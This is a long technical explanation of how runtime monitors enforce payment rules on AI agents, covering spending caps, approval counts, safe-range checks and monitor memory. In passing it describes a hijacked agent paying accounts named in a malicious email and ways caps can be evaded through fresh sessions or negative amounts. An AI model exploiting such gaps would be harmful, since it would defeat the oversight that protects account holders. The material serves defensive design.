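Under a cap of 500 euros per calendar day, an agent can pay 500 euros at 23:50 and another 500 at 00:10, spending 1,000 euros in 20 minutes. A sliding 24-hour cap would block any further payment until 23:50 the next evening. Since 24 hours can overlap two calendar days, a calendar cap allows up to twice the stated amount in that time.

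A sliding cap normally keeps each calendar day under the limit too, except on the day each year when the clocks go back. Sunday 25 October 2026 has 25 hours in Berlin, so payments of 500 euros at 00:05 and 23:55 are 24 hours and 50 minutes apart. Both pass the sliding cap, although the day's total is 1,000 euros.

To write a calendar cap in MFOTL, the log needs the local date as data. With an event day(d) at every time point, the formula groups the payments by date and tests only today's group:

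`always ∀d ∀s ((day(d) and [SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,1499] (pay(x, y) and day(d) and tp(t))](s; d)) → s ≤ 500)`.

The 1,500-minute interval covers a 25-hour day and lets a monitor discard older payments. The date must come from the system's clock in a fixed time zone, not from an argument that the agent fills in.

Every time window in Dogwood ends at the current call. AWS refers users to a different control for rules that reset at midnight, though InfoQ reports that windows tied to the clock are planned for the language. AWS limits windows to 24 hours, so it can't run the limit that Basin and colleagues use as their main example, 10,000 dollars of card withdrawals in 31 days.

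A sliding window is better for limiting how much a faulty or hijacked agent can lose in a short time. A calendar cap makes more sense when it has to match a bank's daily limit, and users find it easier to predict. With a sliding cap, the refusal message should state when the agent can spend more.

### Money that comes back, and other currencies

If Omar returns 100 euros, the rule's author has to decide whether the agent may spend them again. Let returned(x, y) be the event that recipient x sends back y euros. A natural way to write a net cap per recipient is to require s − z ≤ 500 whenever the sum s of payments and the sum z of returns both exist. This leaves almost all recipients uncapped. If a recipient has never returned anything, their returns form an empty group with no sum z, so the rule never applies to them.

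A single sum with negative amounts for returned money avoids the problem:

`[SUM v (v, t). once[0,1439] ((pay(x, v) or ∃y (returned(x, y) and v = −y)) and tp(t))](s; x)`.

A return can still distort the sum if it arrives after the original payment has left the window. If the agent paid 400 euros on Monday and the recipient returns them on Thursday, Thursday's sum starts at −400 and the agent can spend 900 euros that day. A cap meant to limit damage is safer if it ignores returns, or subtracts a return only while the original payment is still in the window. The gate should also reject payments with zero or negative amounts, because pay(Omar, −400) would lower the sum in the same way.

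Amounts in different currencies can't be added without conversion. Grouping by currency gives each currency its own cap, so an agent that can pay in euros, dollars and pounds has three budgets. For one overall cap, the system should convert each payment at the exchange rate on the day it is made and store the result. Otherwise, a change in exchange rates could push the total over the cap without any new payment.

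### Two approvals are not two approvers

AWS has an example rule that permits an action after at least two matching events. AWS warns that the count refers to events and not to different people, so one supervisor who clicks twice satisfies it. A rule that requires two people needs the approver a as an argument of the event, and this time the formula must leave out the time point:

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → ∃n ([CNT a (a). once approve(a, x, y)](n; x, y) and n ≥ 2))`.

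Repeated approvals by the same person merge into one binding. This merging can make a sum of payments wrong, but a count of distinct values requires it. According to InfoQ, Dogwood has an operator for distinct counts, `count_distinct_within`, but AWS's guide to the hosted service names only `count` and `sum`.

The approvers' names also need a canonical form. If the log contains both "Ana" and "ana", one person counts as two, and the gate allows a payment that it should stop.

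AWS's hosted service identifies a session by its session number together with the user's identity, so two supervisors who call the gateway under their own names have separate histories, even with the same session number. Neither history would contain both approvals, so the approval tool has to return each approver's name as an output in the agent's own session.

Distinct counts are also useful as limits. A rule that an agent may pay at most three different recipients in 24 hours is

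`always ∀n ([CNT x (x). once[0,1439] ∃y pay(x, y)](n) → n ≤ 3)`.

Even if every payment is small, this restricts an agent that follows planted instructions to pay a long list of accounts.

### Limits that end with the session

Each of AWS's caps applies to a single session. The software calling the gateway chooses the session number, and a new number starts an empty history. With a cap of $60,000 per session, a caller can therefore trade almost $600,000 across ten sessions. For this reason, AWS advises against relying on such a limit as a security control when the caller might want to evade it.

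Concurrent sessions don't share a total either. AWS gives the example of a limit of ten transfers per day across all of a customer's sessions, which it says Dogwood can't enforce however the rule is worded. Even an honest caller's total can reset, because changing any temporal rule ends the open sessions and earlier payments no longer count.

AWS's documentation gives conflicting accounts of what happens to a call without a session number. The guide says such requests fail when the engine has a temporal policy, but the banking tutorial says the service generates a number. If the tutorial is right, a client that never sends a session number gets a new budget for every call.

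A daily cap needs a total that is kept for each account across sessions. One way is to merge the events of all sessions into one trace and group the sum by the account c, as in the formula above. Alternatively, the payment service can store the total and check it in the same database transaction as the payment, which also covers payments that bypass the gateway, such as those the owner makes by hand. A lower session cap is still useful for stopping a single runaway session early.

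### Keeping a sliding total

A gate could evaluate the cap by rereading the past 24 hours at every request. With 1,000 payments in the window, that means 1,000 additions per decision. It is cheaper to keep a running total for each account and a queue of its allowed payments, with the oldest at the front. When a request for y euros arrives, the gate does the following:

1. While the payment at the front is at least 24 hours old, remove it and subtract its amount from the total.
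2. If the total plus y exceeds 500, refuse the request.
3. Otherwise, put the payment at the back of the queue, add y to the total and allow the request.

| Request | Removed from the queue | Total before | Total with the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:01, 120 | | 0 | 120 | allow |
| Monday 14:00, 300 | | 120 | 420 | allow |
| Monday 18:00, 100 | | 420 | 520 | refuse |
| Tuesday 09:05, 100 | 120 | 300 | 400 | allow |

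Every payment enters and leaves the queue once, so the average work per request is constant regardless of the window's length, although a single request after a quiet period may have to remove many payments. Memory grows with the number of allowed payments in the window, not with the length of the session. Stream languages express the same running total as an equation.

Basin and colleagues use this method for any aggregation directly over "once" with a time window. Their monitor stores a table with one value per group and updates it when a binding enters or leaves the window. For an average, it stores a sum and a count. For a distinct count, it needs to track how many times each value occurs, because an approver who approved twice must still be counted after the older approval expires.

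Subtraction doesn't work for a maximum, since removing the largest payment doesn't reveal the next largest. When a new payment arrives, a gate can instead delete every earlier payment that is no larger, because those payments would leave the window first and can no longer become the maximum. The oldest remaining payment is then always the largest.

If the queue takes too much memory, 25 hourly subtotals per account can replace it. The gate drops an hour's subtotal only when the whole hour is outside the window. Some payments count for up to an hour too long, so the gate is slightly too strict but never allows more than the cap. In either version, the total has to persist across restarts, or the agent can spend another 500 euros after one.

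Basin and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to check a 31-day spending cap, using artificial logs of 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. They compared their extension of the monitor MonPoly with the database PostgreSQL and the stream-processing tool STREAM.

| Length of log | Withdrawals | MonPoly extension | STREAM | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days | about 1 million | 9 s | 8 s | 76 s |
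| 2,000 days | about 5 million | 48 s | 14 s | 1,650 s |

When the log was five times as long, the monitor took about five times as long to run and the database almost 22 times as long. The monitor used less than 50 megabytes of memory at every log length. STREAM was faster on this rule but ran out of memory on the version with user-set limits, because its query language has no "since" operator and the researchers had to imitate it with explicit timestamps.

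## Making sure the rule can be evaluated over values never seen

An agent can pay recipients that nobody listed in advance, so a rule's variables range over an unlimited set of values. Some formulas stay easy to evaluate over such a set, and others have answers that no monitor can write down. Let payee(x) be the event that a lookup returns x as an existing payee, and compare two formulas:

- `(∃y pay(x, y)) and not once payee(x)`: the agent is paying x, and x was never a known payee.
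- `not once payee(x)`: x was never a known payee.

Suppose the lookups have returned Lena and Omar, and the agent now pays Nora. The formula with "pay" has one answer, x = Nora. Without "pay", every string except "Lena" and "Omar" is an answer.

### Domain independence

The domain is the set of values a variable can take. The trace stays the same in each row below, and only the domain changes.

| Domain | Paid and never a known payee | Never a known payee |
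|---|---|---|
| Lena, Omar, Nora | Nora | Nora |
| Lena, Omar, Nora, Zoe | Nora | Nora, Zoe |
| all strings | Nora | all strings except Lena and Omar |

A formula is domain-independent if, for any given trace, it has the same answers in every domain that contains the trace's values and the formula's constants. *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries* (Raszyk, Basin and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition for database queries. The answers to a domain-independent formula can contain only values from the trace or the formula, so there are finitely many answers.

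Whether a formula is domain-independent is undecidable. Suppose F is any formula without free variables, e is an event that F doesn't mention, and we form `F and not e(x)`. If no trace makes F true, this formula never has any answers, so it is domain-independent. If some trace without e events makes F true, every value in the domain is an answer. A larger domain then adds answers or, if F becomes false there, removes them all, so the formula is not domain-independent. A program that could decide domain independence could therefore decide whether F can ever be true. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do this for all first-order formulas over finite structures.

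### The safe-range check

Tools therefore check a formula's syntax instead. A formula "restricts" a variable if its syntax guarantees that the variable takes its values from recorded events or named constants, and it is safe-range if it restricts every variable. The rules below follow Huerta y Munive's *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) for the temporal operators and Raszyk and colleagues for the rest.

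| Formula | Variables it restricts |
|---|---|
| an event, such as `pay(x, y)` | all its variables |
| `x = 120` | x |
| `A and x = y` | those of A, and both x and y if A restricts one of them |
| `A and B` | those that A or B restricts |
| `A or B` | those that both A and B restrict |
| `not A` | none |
| `∃x A` | those of A, except x |
| `previous A`, `once A` | those of A |
| `A since B` | those of B |

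A safe-range formula restricts all its free variables, and in every subformula `∃x A`, `A` restricts `x`. The check first moves negations inward where it can, so `not (A or B)` becomes `(not A) and (not B)`, and removes double negations. It reads `∀x (A → B)` as `not ∃x (A and not B)`, which is acceptable if `A` restricts `x`.

In `A since B`, only B counts as limiting the variables' values, because B must have held at some point. If B holds now, A never needs to hold, so A may not limit them. Hublet and colleagues also count A when the time window excludes the present, because A must then hold at the current time point.

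The payment rule's violation form, which describes the payments that break the rule, is `pay(x, y) and not once confirm(x, y)`. The check goes through it as follows:

1. `confirm(x, y)` restricts x and y.
2. `once confirm(x, y)` restricts them too.
3. `not once confirm(x, y)` restricts neither.
4. `pay(x, y)` restricts both.
5. "And" needs only one side to restrict each variable, so the whole formula passes.

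The monitor can follow the same structure when it evaluates the rule. At 09:12 in the morning's trace, the only payment is (Omar, 350), and the confirmed pairs are (Lena, 120) and (Omar, 300). The monitor removes the confirmed pairs from the payments and reports the remaining pair, (Omar, 350). The original rule, `pay(x, y) → once confirm(x, y)`, would fail the check with x and y free, because it is true of every pair that the agent is not paying.

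### A harmless formula that a checker rejects

MonPoly and VeriMon, a monitor with a formally verified algorithm, require more than the safe-range condition. They compute a finite table of answers for each part of a formula, so every part must have finitely many answers. This leads to three further requirements:

- Both sides of "or" must have the same variables.
- If `not A` contains variables, it must stand beside a formula that restricts all of them, joined by "and".
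- In `A since B`, every variable of A must also occur in B.

Now suppose a bank wants an extra security code for the first payment to each recipient after a login. This formula finds those payments:

`pay(x, y) and previous ((not ∃z pay(x, z)) since login)`.

The checker rejects the formula because `login` doesn't contain x, so after a login the "since" part is true of every recipient in the world whom the agent has not yet paid. The formula as a whole is harmless, because only the current payment can be an answer.

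Without temporal operators, moving `pay(x, y)` inward would be enough. For example, `pay(x, y) and (blocked(x) or rejected(y))` breaks the requirement for "or", but it is equivalent to `(pay(x, y) and blocked(x)) or (pay(x, y) and rejected(y))`, which meets it. For database queries, rewrites like this can turn every safe-range formula into one whose parts all have finite answers. But in the login formula, `pay(x, y)` is about the present and the "since" part is about earlier time points, so moving `pay(x, y)` inside the "since" part would change the meaning.

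The solution is to describe the recipients whom the agent has already paid since the login, and exclude them:

`pay(x, y) and previous once login and not previous ((not login) since ∃z pay(x, z))`.

| Time point | Event | Not yet paid since login | Already paid since login | Extra code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | login | | | |
| 1 | pay(Lena, 120) | everyone | nobody | yes |
| 2 | pay(Lena, 80) | everyone except Lena | Lena | no |
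| 3 | pay(Omar, 300) | everyone except Lena | Lena | yes |

The two formulas are equivalent as long as a login and a payment never occur at the same time point. To stay within MonPoly's fragment, the rule's author has to make such rewrites, and the resulting formulas are longer and harder to review. However, each part of the formula then has a finite table, and the author can still use aggregation for a spending cap.

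### Getting the monitor to accept more

Huerta y Munive extended VeriMon to accept more formulas with "historically", which means "at every time point up to now" or, with an interval, "at every time point in this window". One of the paper's examples is a fraud search, here in shortened form:

`approved(x, y) and historically[30,34] failed(x, y)`.

The rule matches approved payments that had failed throughout a five-minute period half an hour earlier. If the log has no time points in that period, the "historically" part is true for all x and y because there is nothing to check, so older versions of VeriMon reject the rule.

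The extended version tracks dynamic free variables, the variables that can affect a formula's truth at a particular time point. When the window is empty, x and y have no effect, so the monitor stores a marker for "true for all values" instead of a table. Combining the marker with `approved(x, y)` leaves the approved payments unchanged. Before the run, a static check works out which sets of variables each part of the formula may depend on, here {x, y} or none, and whether the monitor can combine them. Huerta y Munive proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the extended monitor's output is correct.

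The search can correctly flag payments that the rule's author didn't expect. It flags every approved payment when nothing happened between 30 and 34 minutes earlier, which is always the case in the first half hour of a log. The paper also gives an older, longer encoding of "historically" as equivalent, but that encoding requires at least one failure in the window, so it returns nothing when the window is empty. Adding `and once[30,34] failed(x, y)` to the short formula has the same effect.

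This relaxed check still rejects the login formula, because it doesn't relax the requirement for "since". It also builds on the oldest version of VeriMon, which has no aggregation, so it can't handle a spending cap.

Raszyk and colleagues go further and accept every formula of the relational calculus, which is first-order logic over a finite database, without temporal operators. They translate each formula into two safe-range formulas. One tests whether the original has infinitely many answers, and the other returns the answers if it doesn't. Consider the suppliers for whom a single person has checked every invoice:

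`supplier(x) and ∃r ∀v (invoice(x, v) → checked(r, v))`.

Only suppliers can be answers, and the formula is domain-independent, but it fails the safe-range check because nothing restricts r. The translation handles this by considering a person r who appears nowhere in the data. Every event that mentions such a person is false, so the condition on r reduces to "x has no invoices". The translated formula therefore accepts a supplier if it has no invoices, or if somebody who has checked at least one invoice has checked all of this supplier's. The original formula also accepts suppliers without invoices, but this was easy to miss, and someone writing a payment rule may want to exclude them.

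If the formula must also return r, it has infinitely many answers whenever some supplier has no invoices, because any value of r then satisfies it. Otherwise, it has finitely many. Evaluating the test formula shows which case applies to the current database, whereas a syntactic check has to reject the formula outright.

The translation also keeps intermediate results small. If a log contains 200 recipients and 1,000 amounts, restricting the two variables separately can produce 200,000 combinations, even if it records only 300 payments. Raszyk and colleagues restrict the variables together where they can, using pairs that occurred in the same record. In their tests, this was faster than an earlier translation and several other approaches. The method's main limitation is that it evaluates one database state, not a trace. A temporal extension existed by 2022, but according to Huerta y Munive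 it still lacked a formal proof and was not part of VeriMon.

### One code for all unseen values

DejaVu, a monitor for rules about the past, does not need a safe-range check. It numbers values in the order in which they appear and writes the numbers in binary. It reserves the code that consists only of ones for all values that have not appeared yet. With two bits, after Lena and Omar have appeared, the codes are:

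| Code | Stands for |
|---|---|
| 00 | Lena |
| 01 | Omar |
| 10 | free for the next new value |
| 11 | all values never seen |

The monitor stores a set of codes as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that tests one bit after another and ends in "yes" or "no". The set for `once payee(x)` is {00, 01}. Negation swaps "yes" and "no", which gives {10, 11}, where the reserved code 11 represents the infinitely many strings not yet seen. If Nora appears next, she gets the code 10. She can move from 11 to 10 without changing earlier results because neither code had any events, so the monitor has treated them alike until then. `∃x` is true if at least one code is in the set, and `∀x` is true if all codes are, including 11. When the free codes run out, the monitor needs longer ones. Twenty bits are enough for 1,048,575 values and the reserved code.

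DejaVu can therefore evaluate the login formula as it stands. However, its codes record the order in which values appear, not their size. With this encoding alone, the monitor cannot compare the sizes of amounts or add them up, so it cannot check the spending cap.

Time limits can also slow a monitor down. *Reelay* (2026) presents a monitor that uses the same BDD technique for rules without time limits, and compares it with DejaVu. On three rules without time limits, DejaVu averaged between 3.8 and 19.5 microseconds per event, and Reelay between 1.0 and 15.1. Both are negligible next to the time a tool call takes. On the two benchmarks with time limits, DejaVu did not finish before the timeout. Reelay also slowed down with longer limits, but much less. The payment rule has a one-hour window, so anyone considering DejaVu for it should first test it with a window of that length.

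Hublet and colleagues use another monitor, WhyMon, which accepts all MFOTL formulas whose "until" operators have a deadline. It can also output a proof of each verdict, which helps an auditor understand why a payment failed.

### Mode checks for privacy rules

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) adapts a method from logic programming to HIPAA, the US law on health data. Many of HIPAA's clauses have the form `∀p ∀q ∀m (send(p, q, m) → …)`, where p sends message m to q. There are infinitely many possible messages, but only those that somebody sent can break the rule. The paper's logic therefore requires a restricting condition such as `send(p, q, m)` with every quantifier, and a mode check confirms that finitely many values satisfy it.

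A mode marks each argument of a relation as an input or an output, meaning that once the inputs have values, only finitely many outputs are possible. For example, in the relation `under(h, d)` from the web-address rule, the host `h` is an input and the domain `d` is an output, because a host is under only a few domains. The check works from left to right and passes values along, so it accepts `visit(h) and under(h, d)` even though `under(h, d)` alone has infinitely many answers. A safe-range check that requires each part to have finitely many answers by itself would reject this formula.

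All 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health data fit this scheme, in that an algorithm can fill in every quantifier. Garg and colleagues estimate that software can settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 others. The remaining conditions, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious, need human judgement.

Temporal operators make modes more complicated, because a value from the current event was not available when the monitor processed earlier events. In `pay(x, y) and once owner(x, p)`, suppose a bank register returns the owner p of a given account x but cannot list all accounts, so the monitor cannot prepare a table of owners in advance. It has to wait for the payment, take x from it and then look back for the owner.

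*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) separates such cases by determining whether each input comes from the same or an earlier time point, or only from a later one. The monitor keeps tables where it can and searches the stored log for the rest. Compared with searching the log for everything, this was up to 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast on artificial logs with rules from HIPAA, and up to 1.5 times as fast with rules from GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. However, the system has to keep the log, and a person has to declare the modes. If they wrongly declare an output finite, the search may never end.

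### How to read a rejection

When a formula leaves a variable unrestricted, the rule's author should first look for an event that supplies the variable's value. If there is none, the formula probably lacks a condition. Someone who submits `not once payee(x)` as a violation most likely forgot the condition that the agent is paying x.

The check also catches the two faulty payment rules that could never report a violation. The formula `always ∃x ∃y (pay(x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y))` fails the check because nothing restricts x and y, and the formula with the misplaced parentheses fails for the same reason.

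A rule can pass the check and still be wrong. The formula that allowed 900 euros to go to Ana passes, because the payment event supplies both values. The formula that lets any recent confirmation cover any payment also passes.

If an event does supply the variable but stands in the wrong place, as in the login formula, the author needs an equivalent formula or a monitor that accepts the original. Adding any condition that satisfies the checker is dangerous. For example, this version of the login formula passes:

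`pay(x, y) and previous ((not ∃z pay(x, z)) since (login and once payee(x)))`.

Now x occurs on both sides of "since", but the added condition limits the formula to recipients who were already known at the login. If the agent later finds a new account number in a malicious email and pays it, the bank won't require the extra code.

### What "for every" ranges over

In MFOTL, `∀x` ranges over the whole domain at every time point, including account numbers that will first appear next week. If a rule is safe-range, a monitor can evaluate it using only the active domain. Hublet and colleagues define this as the formula's constants and all event arguments up to the current time point. For the payment rule on the morning's trace, the active domain is {Lena, 120} after the first event and grows to {Lena, 120, Omar, 300} at time point 2.

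For other formulas, the two domains can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the agent may close the month's accounts only after somebody has reviewed every payee, and the author writes

`always (close → ∀x once review(x))`.

Over the whole domain, the condition is never true, because nobody can review infinitely many strings, so the gate always refuses. Over the active domain, somebody would have to review the number 120 as well, since it is an argument of an event. The author should name the group that matters:

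`always (close → ∀x (once payee(x) → once review(x)))`.

This formula has the same meaning over both domains. If the possible values are fixed, the rule's author can also list them. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* gives the example of the answer "neither a nor b", which means c if the domain is {a, b, c} but leaves infinitely many possibilities if the domain is infinite.

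The rule for closing the accounts applies to a new payee as soon as a lookup returns it. If somebody has reviewed all ten known payees by 10:00, the agent may close the accounts then. If a lookup returns an eleventh payee at 10:05, the gate blocks further requests to close the accounts until somebody has reviewed that payee too. The decision at 10:00 remains correct because the condition refers only to events up to that time.

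## How a monitor evaluates the rule and how its memory grows

A rule that passes the safe-range check has finitely many answers at every time point, so a monitor can store them in a table. It makes one table for each part of the formula, starting with the innermost. It can discard most of these tables after processing an event, but it must keep those for "once", "since" and "previous" until the next event, and these determine how much memory it needs.

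The method comes from database research. Jan Chomicki's *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (1995) showed how to check rules about a database's past without storing all its earlier states, by adding auxiliary tables that hold only the historical information the rules require. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) extended his approach to future operators with a deadline. MonPoly uses their algorithm.

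### One table for each part of the formula

| Formula | How the monitor computes its table |
|---|---|
| an event | copy the arguments of the current event |
| `A and B` | join: combine the rows of A and B that agree on their shared variables |
| `A and not B` | anti-join: keep the rows of A that match no row of B |
| `A or B` | put the rows of both into one table |
| `∃x A` | remove the column x, then remove duplicate rows |
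| `previous A` | use A's table from the previous time point |
| `once[I] A` | store A's rows with their ages, and use those whose age lies in I |
| `A since[I] B` | store B's rows in the same way, but delete a row as soon as A fails for it |

For example, the monitor finds refunds larger than an earlier charge by evaluating `refund(o, r) and once charge(o, a) and a < r`. If the agent requests refund(17, 9000) and the stored charges are (17, 8000) and (18, 2500), the join on o gives one row, (17, 9000, 8000), which stays in the result because 8000 < 9000.

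The payment rule's violation form is `pay(x, y) and not once[0,60] confirm(x, y)`. Its stored table has three columns: recipient, amount and age in minutes. At every event, the monitor does the following:

1. Add the time since the last event to each age.
2. Delete the rows older than 60 minutes.
3. If the event is a confirmation, add its pair with age 0.
4. If the event is a payment, look for its pair in the table, and report a violation if it isn't there.

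| Time point | Event | Stored table after the event | Anti-join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 09:00 | confirm(Lena, 120) | (Lena, 120, 0) | empty |
| 1, 09:01 | pay(Lena, 120) | (Lena, 120, 1) | empty |
| 2, 09:10 | confirm(Omar, 300) | (Lena, 120, 10), (Omar, 300, 0) | empty |
| 3, 09:12 | pay(Omar, 350) | (Lena, 120, 12), (Omar, 300, 2) | **(Omar, 350)** |
| 4, 09:30 | confirm(Lena, 80) | (Lena, 120, 30), (Omar, 300, 20), (Lena, 80, 0) | empty |
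| 5, 09:30 | pay(Lena, 80) | the same three rows | empty |
| 6, 10:05 | pay(Omar, 300) | (Omar, 300, 55), (Lena, 80, 35) | empty |
| 7, 10:05 | pay(Lena, 120) | the same two rows | **(Lena, 120)** |

Payments never enter the stored table, because no part of the rule looks for past payments.

If the user can also withdraw consent, the condition becomes `(not revoke(x)) since[0,60] confirm(x, y)`. When the user revokes consent for Lena, the monitor deletes all of Lena's rows. It deletes rows before it adds new ones, so if one time point contains both a revocation and a new confirmation for Lena, the confirmation remains. An author who wants the revocation to take precedence can give each event its own time point or add a separate condition.

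*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes how to run such a rule. The user supplies a log, a file with the formula, and a file that declares the events and their argument types. Without a log file, MonPoly reads events as they arrive. Logs often count time in seconds, and MonPoly does too unless the formula names another unit. The 60-minute window must then be written `[0,60m]`, because `[0,60]` would mean one minute and make the correct payment to Omar at 10:05 a violation.

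### What the payment rule has to remember

Without a time limit, the monitor can't discard any confirmed pair. Suppose the user confirmed (Omar, 300) in only one of two traces, but the monitor ended both in the same state. If the agent then requested pay(Omar, 300), the monitor would give the same verdict on both traces, and one verdict would be wrong. The same argument applies to every pair, so each set of confirmed pairs needs its own state, whatever data structure the monitor uses.

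A service might receive 10,000 confirmations a day, each for a new pair. An account number has up to 34 characters, and the amount and time take 8 bytes each. Doubling the total to allow for the lookup structure gives about 100 bytes per row.

| Time limit in the rule | Rows | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| one hour, confirmations spread evenly over the day | 417 | 42 kB |
| one hour, all confirmations in the same hour | 10,000 | 1 MB |
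| 24 hours | 10,000 | 1 MB |
| none, after one day | 10,000 | 1 MB |
| none, after one year | 3,650,000 | 365 MB |

An ordinary server can hold 365 megabytes, but the table keeps growing as long as new pairs arrive. If the rule has no time limit, repeated pairs take no extra memory. A company with 500 suppliers and 1,000 different amounts can have at most 500,000 pairs, or 50 megabytes, however many years the monitor runs.

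Basin and colleagues (2008) prove a general bound of this kind. The number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in the number of distinct values that have appeared so far, regardless of the trace's length. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of columns in any table, which is three for the payment rule. The bound requires that every part with a stored table have finitely many answers and that the number of consecutive time points sharing a clock time be limited. For an earlier method, whose logic can quantify over time points, the only memory bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of the quantifiers.

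How many rows one pair needs depends on the window. Suppose the user confirms 120 euros for Lena at 09:00 and again at 10:00.

- With `once[0,60]`, only the later confirmation matters, because it expires last.
- With `once[30,∞]`, which requires a confirmation at least 30 minutes old, only the earlier one matters. The monitor can also stop counting its age at 30.
- With `once[30,90]`, both matter. At 10:15 only the earlier confirmation is in the window, and at 10:40 only the later one.

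A monitor that keeps unnecessary rows can become slow. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) compares several monitors on rules without data. MonPoly did not scale on one of these rules because it stored every occurrence of the right side of "since" within the window. On many of the others, each tested with a million time points, MonPoly's running time hardly changed with the length of the window.

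### Verdicts that arrive late

For a rule about the future, the monitor also has to store time points it can't evaluate yet. For example, the receipt rule has the violation form `pay(x, y) and not eventually[0,60] receipt(x, y)`. Suppose the morning's trace contains no receipts. The deadline for Lena's payment at 09:01 is 10:01, but the monitor can't detect that this time has passed until the next event arrives, at 10:05. The deadline for Omar's payment at 09:12 is 10:12, but the trace ends at 10:05, so the monitor never reports that violation. Adding a clock event to the log every minute would fix this.

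Combining rules into one formula can delay verdicts that were already certain. The algorithm evaluates a time point only when the tables for all the formula's temporal parts are ready. If one formula covers both missing confirmations and missing receipts, the monitor can't report the 350 euros to Omar until after 10:12, although the missing confirmation was clear at 09:12. The two conditions should be separate rules.

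Memory for rules that refer to the future depends on the number of time points in the window. If the clock counts whole minutes and an agent makes 5,000 calls within one minute, the monitor may have to keep 5,000 tables, one for each time point. The proof therefore limits the number of time points that can share a clock time. This limit makes no difference for the payment rule, because two confirmations of the same pair in the same minute have the same age and merge into one row.

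Events themselves can also arrive late. If the confirmation screen and the payment tool report to the monitor over separate connections, a payment may arrive before its confirmation. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) adds a third truth value, "unknown", for verdicts that a missing message could still change. Late messages cannot change a "true" or "false" verdict. The monitor needs a way to determine that no events are missing, such as a sequence number on every event. A gate that receives "unknown" should wait or refuse the call. The prototype processed hundreds of events per second, so each event took several milliseconds at most.

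### Time per event

The monitor should store the clock time of each confirmation, which never changes, instead of its age, because updating the ages in a table with 10,000 rows would take 10,000 additions at every event. It should keep the rows in a queue, as with the sliding sum for a spending cap. With an index on recipient and amount, checking a payment takes one lookup, and the average time per event hardly depends on the table's size.

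Other formulas can be much slower. The number of tables grows with the length of the formula, and the size of a table can grow with each additional variable. With n distinct values, a part of the formula with k free variables can have up to nᵏ rows. This happens when the variables don't occur together in an event. Suppose a log contains 300 payments with 40 different amounts, and 5 reviewers. These formulas have the same answers:

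- `∃x (once pay(x, y) and once reviewer(r))` first builds 300 × 5 = 1,500 rows, then removes x and the duplicates, which leaves 200.
- `(∃x once pay(x, y)) and once reviewer(r)` first reduces the payments to 40 amounts, then builds 40 × 5 = 200 rows.

The MonPoly guide recommends the second kind of formula. MonPoly's `-check` option prints the formula after automatic rewriting, so the rule's author can look for such simplifications before running the monitor.

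In published measurements, checking a simple rule takes microseconds per event. MonPoly took roughly 10 microseconds per withdrawal to check the 31-day spending cap. DejaVu took about 27 microseconds per event, but on a different rule, so these figures don't show which tool is faster. To check a very large log, a team that included Google researchers split its 26 billion events by their data and ran MonPoly on the parts in parallel. The log covered two years, so it averaged about 400 events per second.

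VeriMon's advantage is its correctness proof. MonPoly includes VeriMon and uses it when the user adds `-verified`. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same rule, without a time limit, on MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu, using recorded calls from STAC, a benchmark of attacks on agents. All three reported 347 violations. DejaVu uses decision diagrams instead of tables, so a fault in one engine is unlikely to have affected the result, though a mistake in the formula would have affected all three.

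An engine without stored tables has to search the event log. InfoQ reports that AWS warns the time to evaluate a Dogwood condition can depend on the length of the log. If a session has 10,000 requests in a day and the engine rereads all earlier requests for each new one, it reads about 50 million records per temporal operator. With a stored table, it would do 10,000 lookups.

### Ways to keep less

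| Method | What the monitor drops | Verdicts that can change |
|---|---|---|
| time window in the rule | events older than the window | payments that rely on an old confirmation become violations |
| discarding useless rows | rows that no later event can use | none |
| approximate summary | the exact pairs | some unconfirmed payments pass |
| retention rule | every record past a certain age | depends on whether the record permits or forbids |

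A time window changes which calls the rule allows. In a test by Kekatos and colleagues, consent lasts 24 time units. An export 12 units after consent is allowed, but the same export at time 48 is a violation. After new consent at time 50, an export at time 60 is allowed. The rule's author should therefore choose the window based on how long a confirmation ought to last, and treat the smaller table as a side benefit.

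Single-use approvals can make the table much smaller. In `pay(x, y) and not previous (not pay(x, y) since confirm(x, y))`, each payment deletes its `(x, y)` pair from the stored table. If the agent makes 99% of the payments that the user confirms, 36,500 rows remain after a year instead of 3.65 million.

The version with approval numbers prevents reuse with `not previous once ∃u ∃w pay(k, u, w)`, so the monitor stores every number ever used, again 3.65 million in a year. But the rule also requires a confirmation with the number k from the past hour. If the application never issues a number twice and the gate refuses unconfirmed payments, any earlier payment with that number must also fall within that hour. The rule's author can therefore replace `previous once` with `previous once[0,60]` without changing any verdict, and the table shrinks to one hour's payments. A monitor can't make this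 change by itself, because the formula doesn't state that numbers are unique.

Tools that store a history instead of tables can also discard data safely. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that calculates in advance how far back its queries can reach, then deletes the records that no later query can use. The lengths of nested windows add up, so `once[0,60] (a and once[0,30] b)` needs 90 minutes of history, because b may have occurred 30 minutes before an event a that is itself 60 minutes old. "Previous" without a time limit has no such cut-off, since the last event may have occurred weeks ago.

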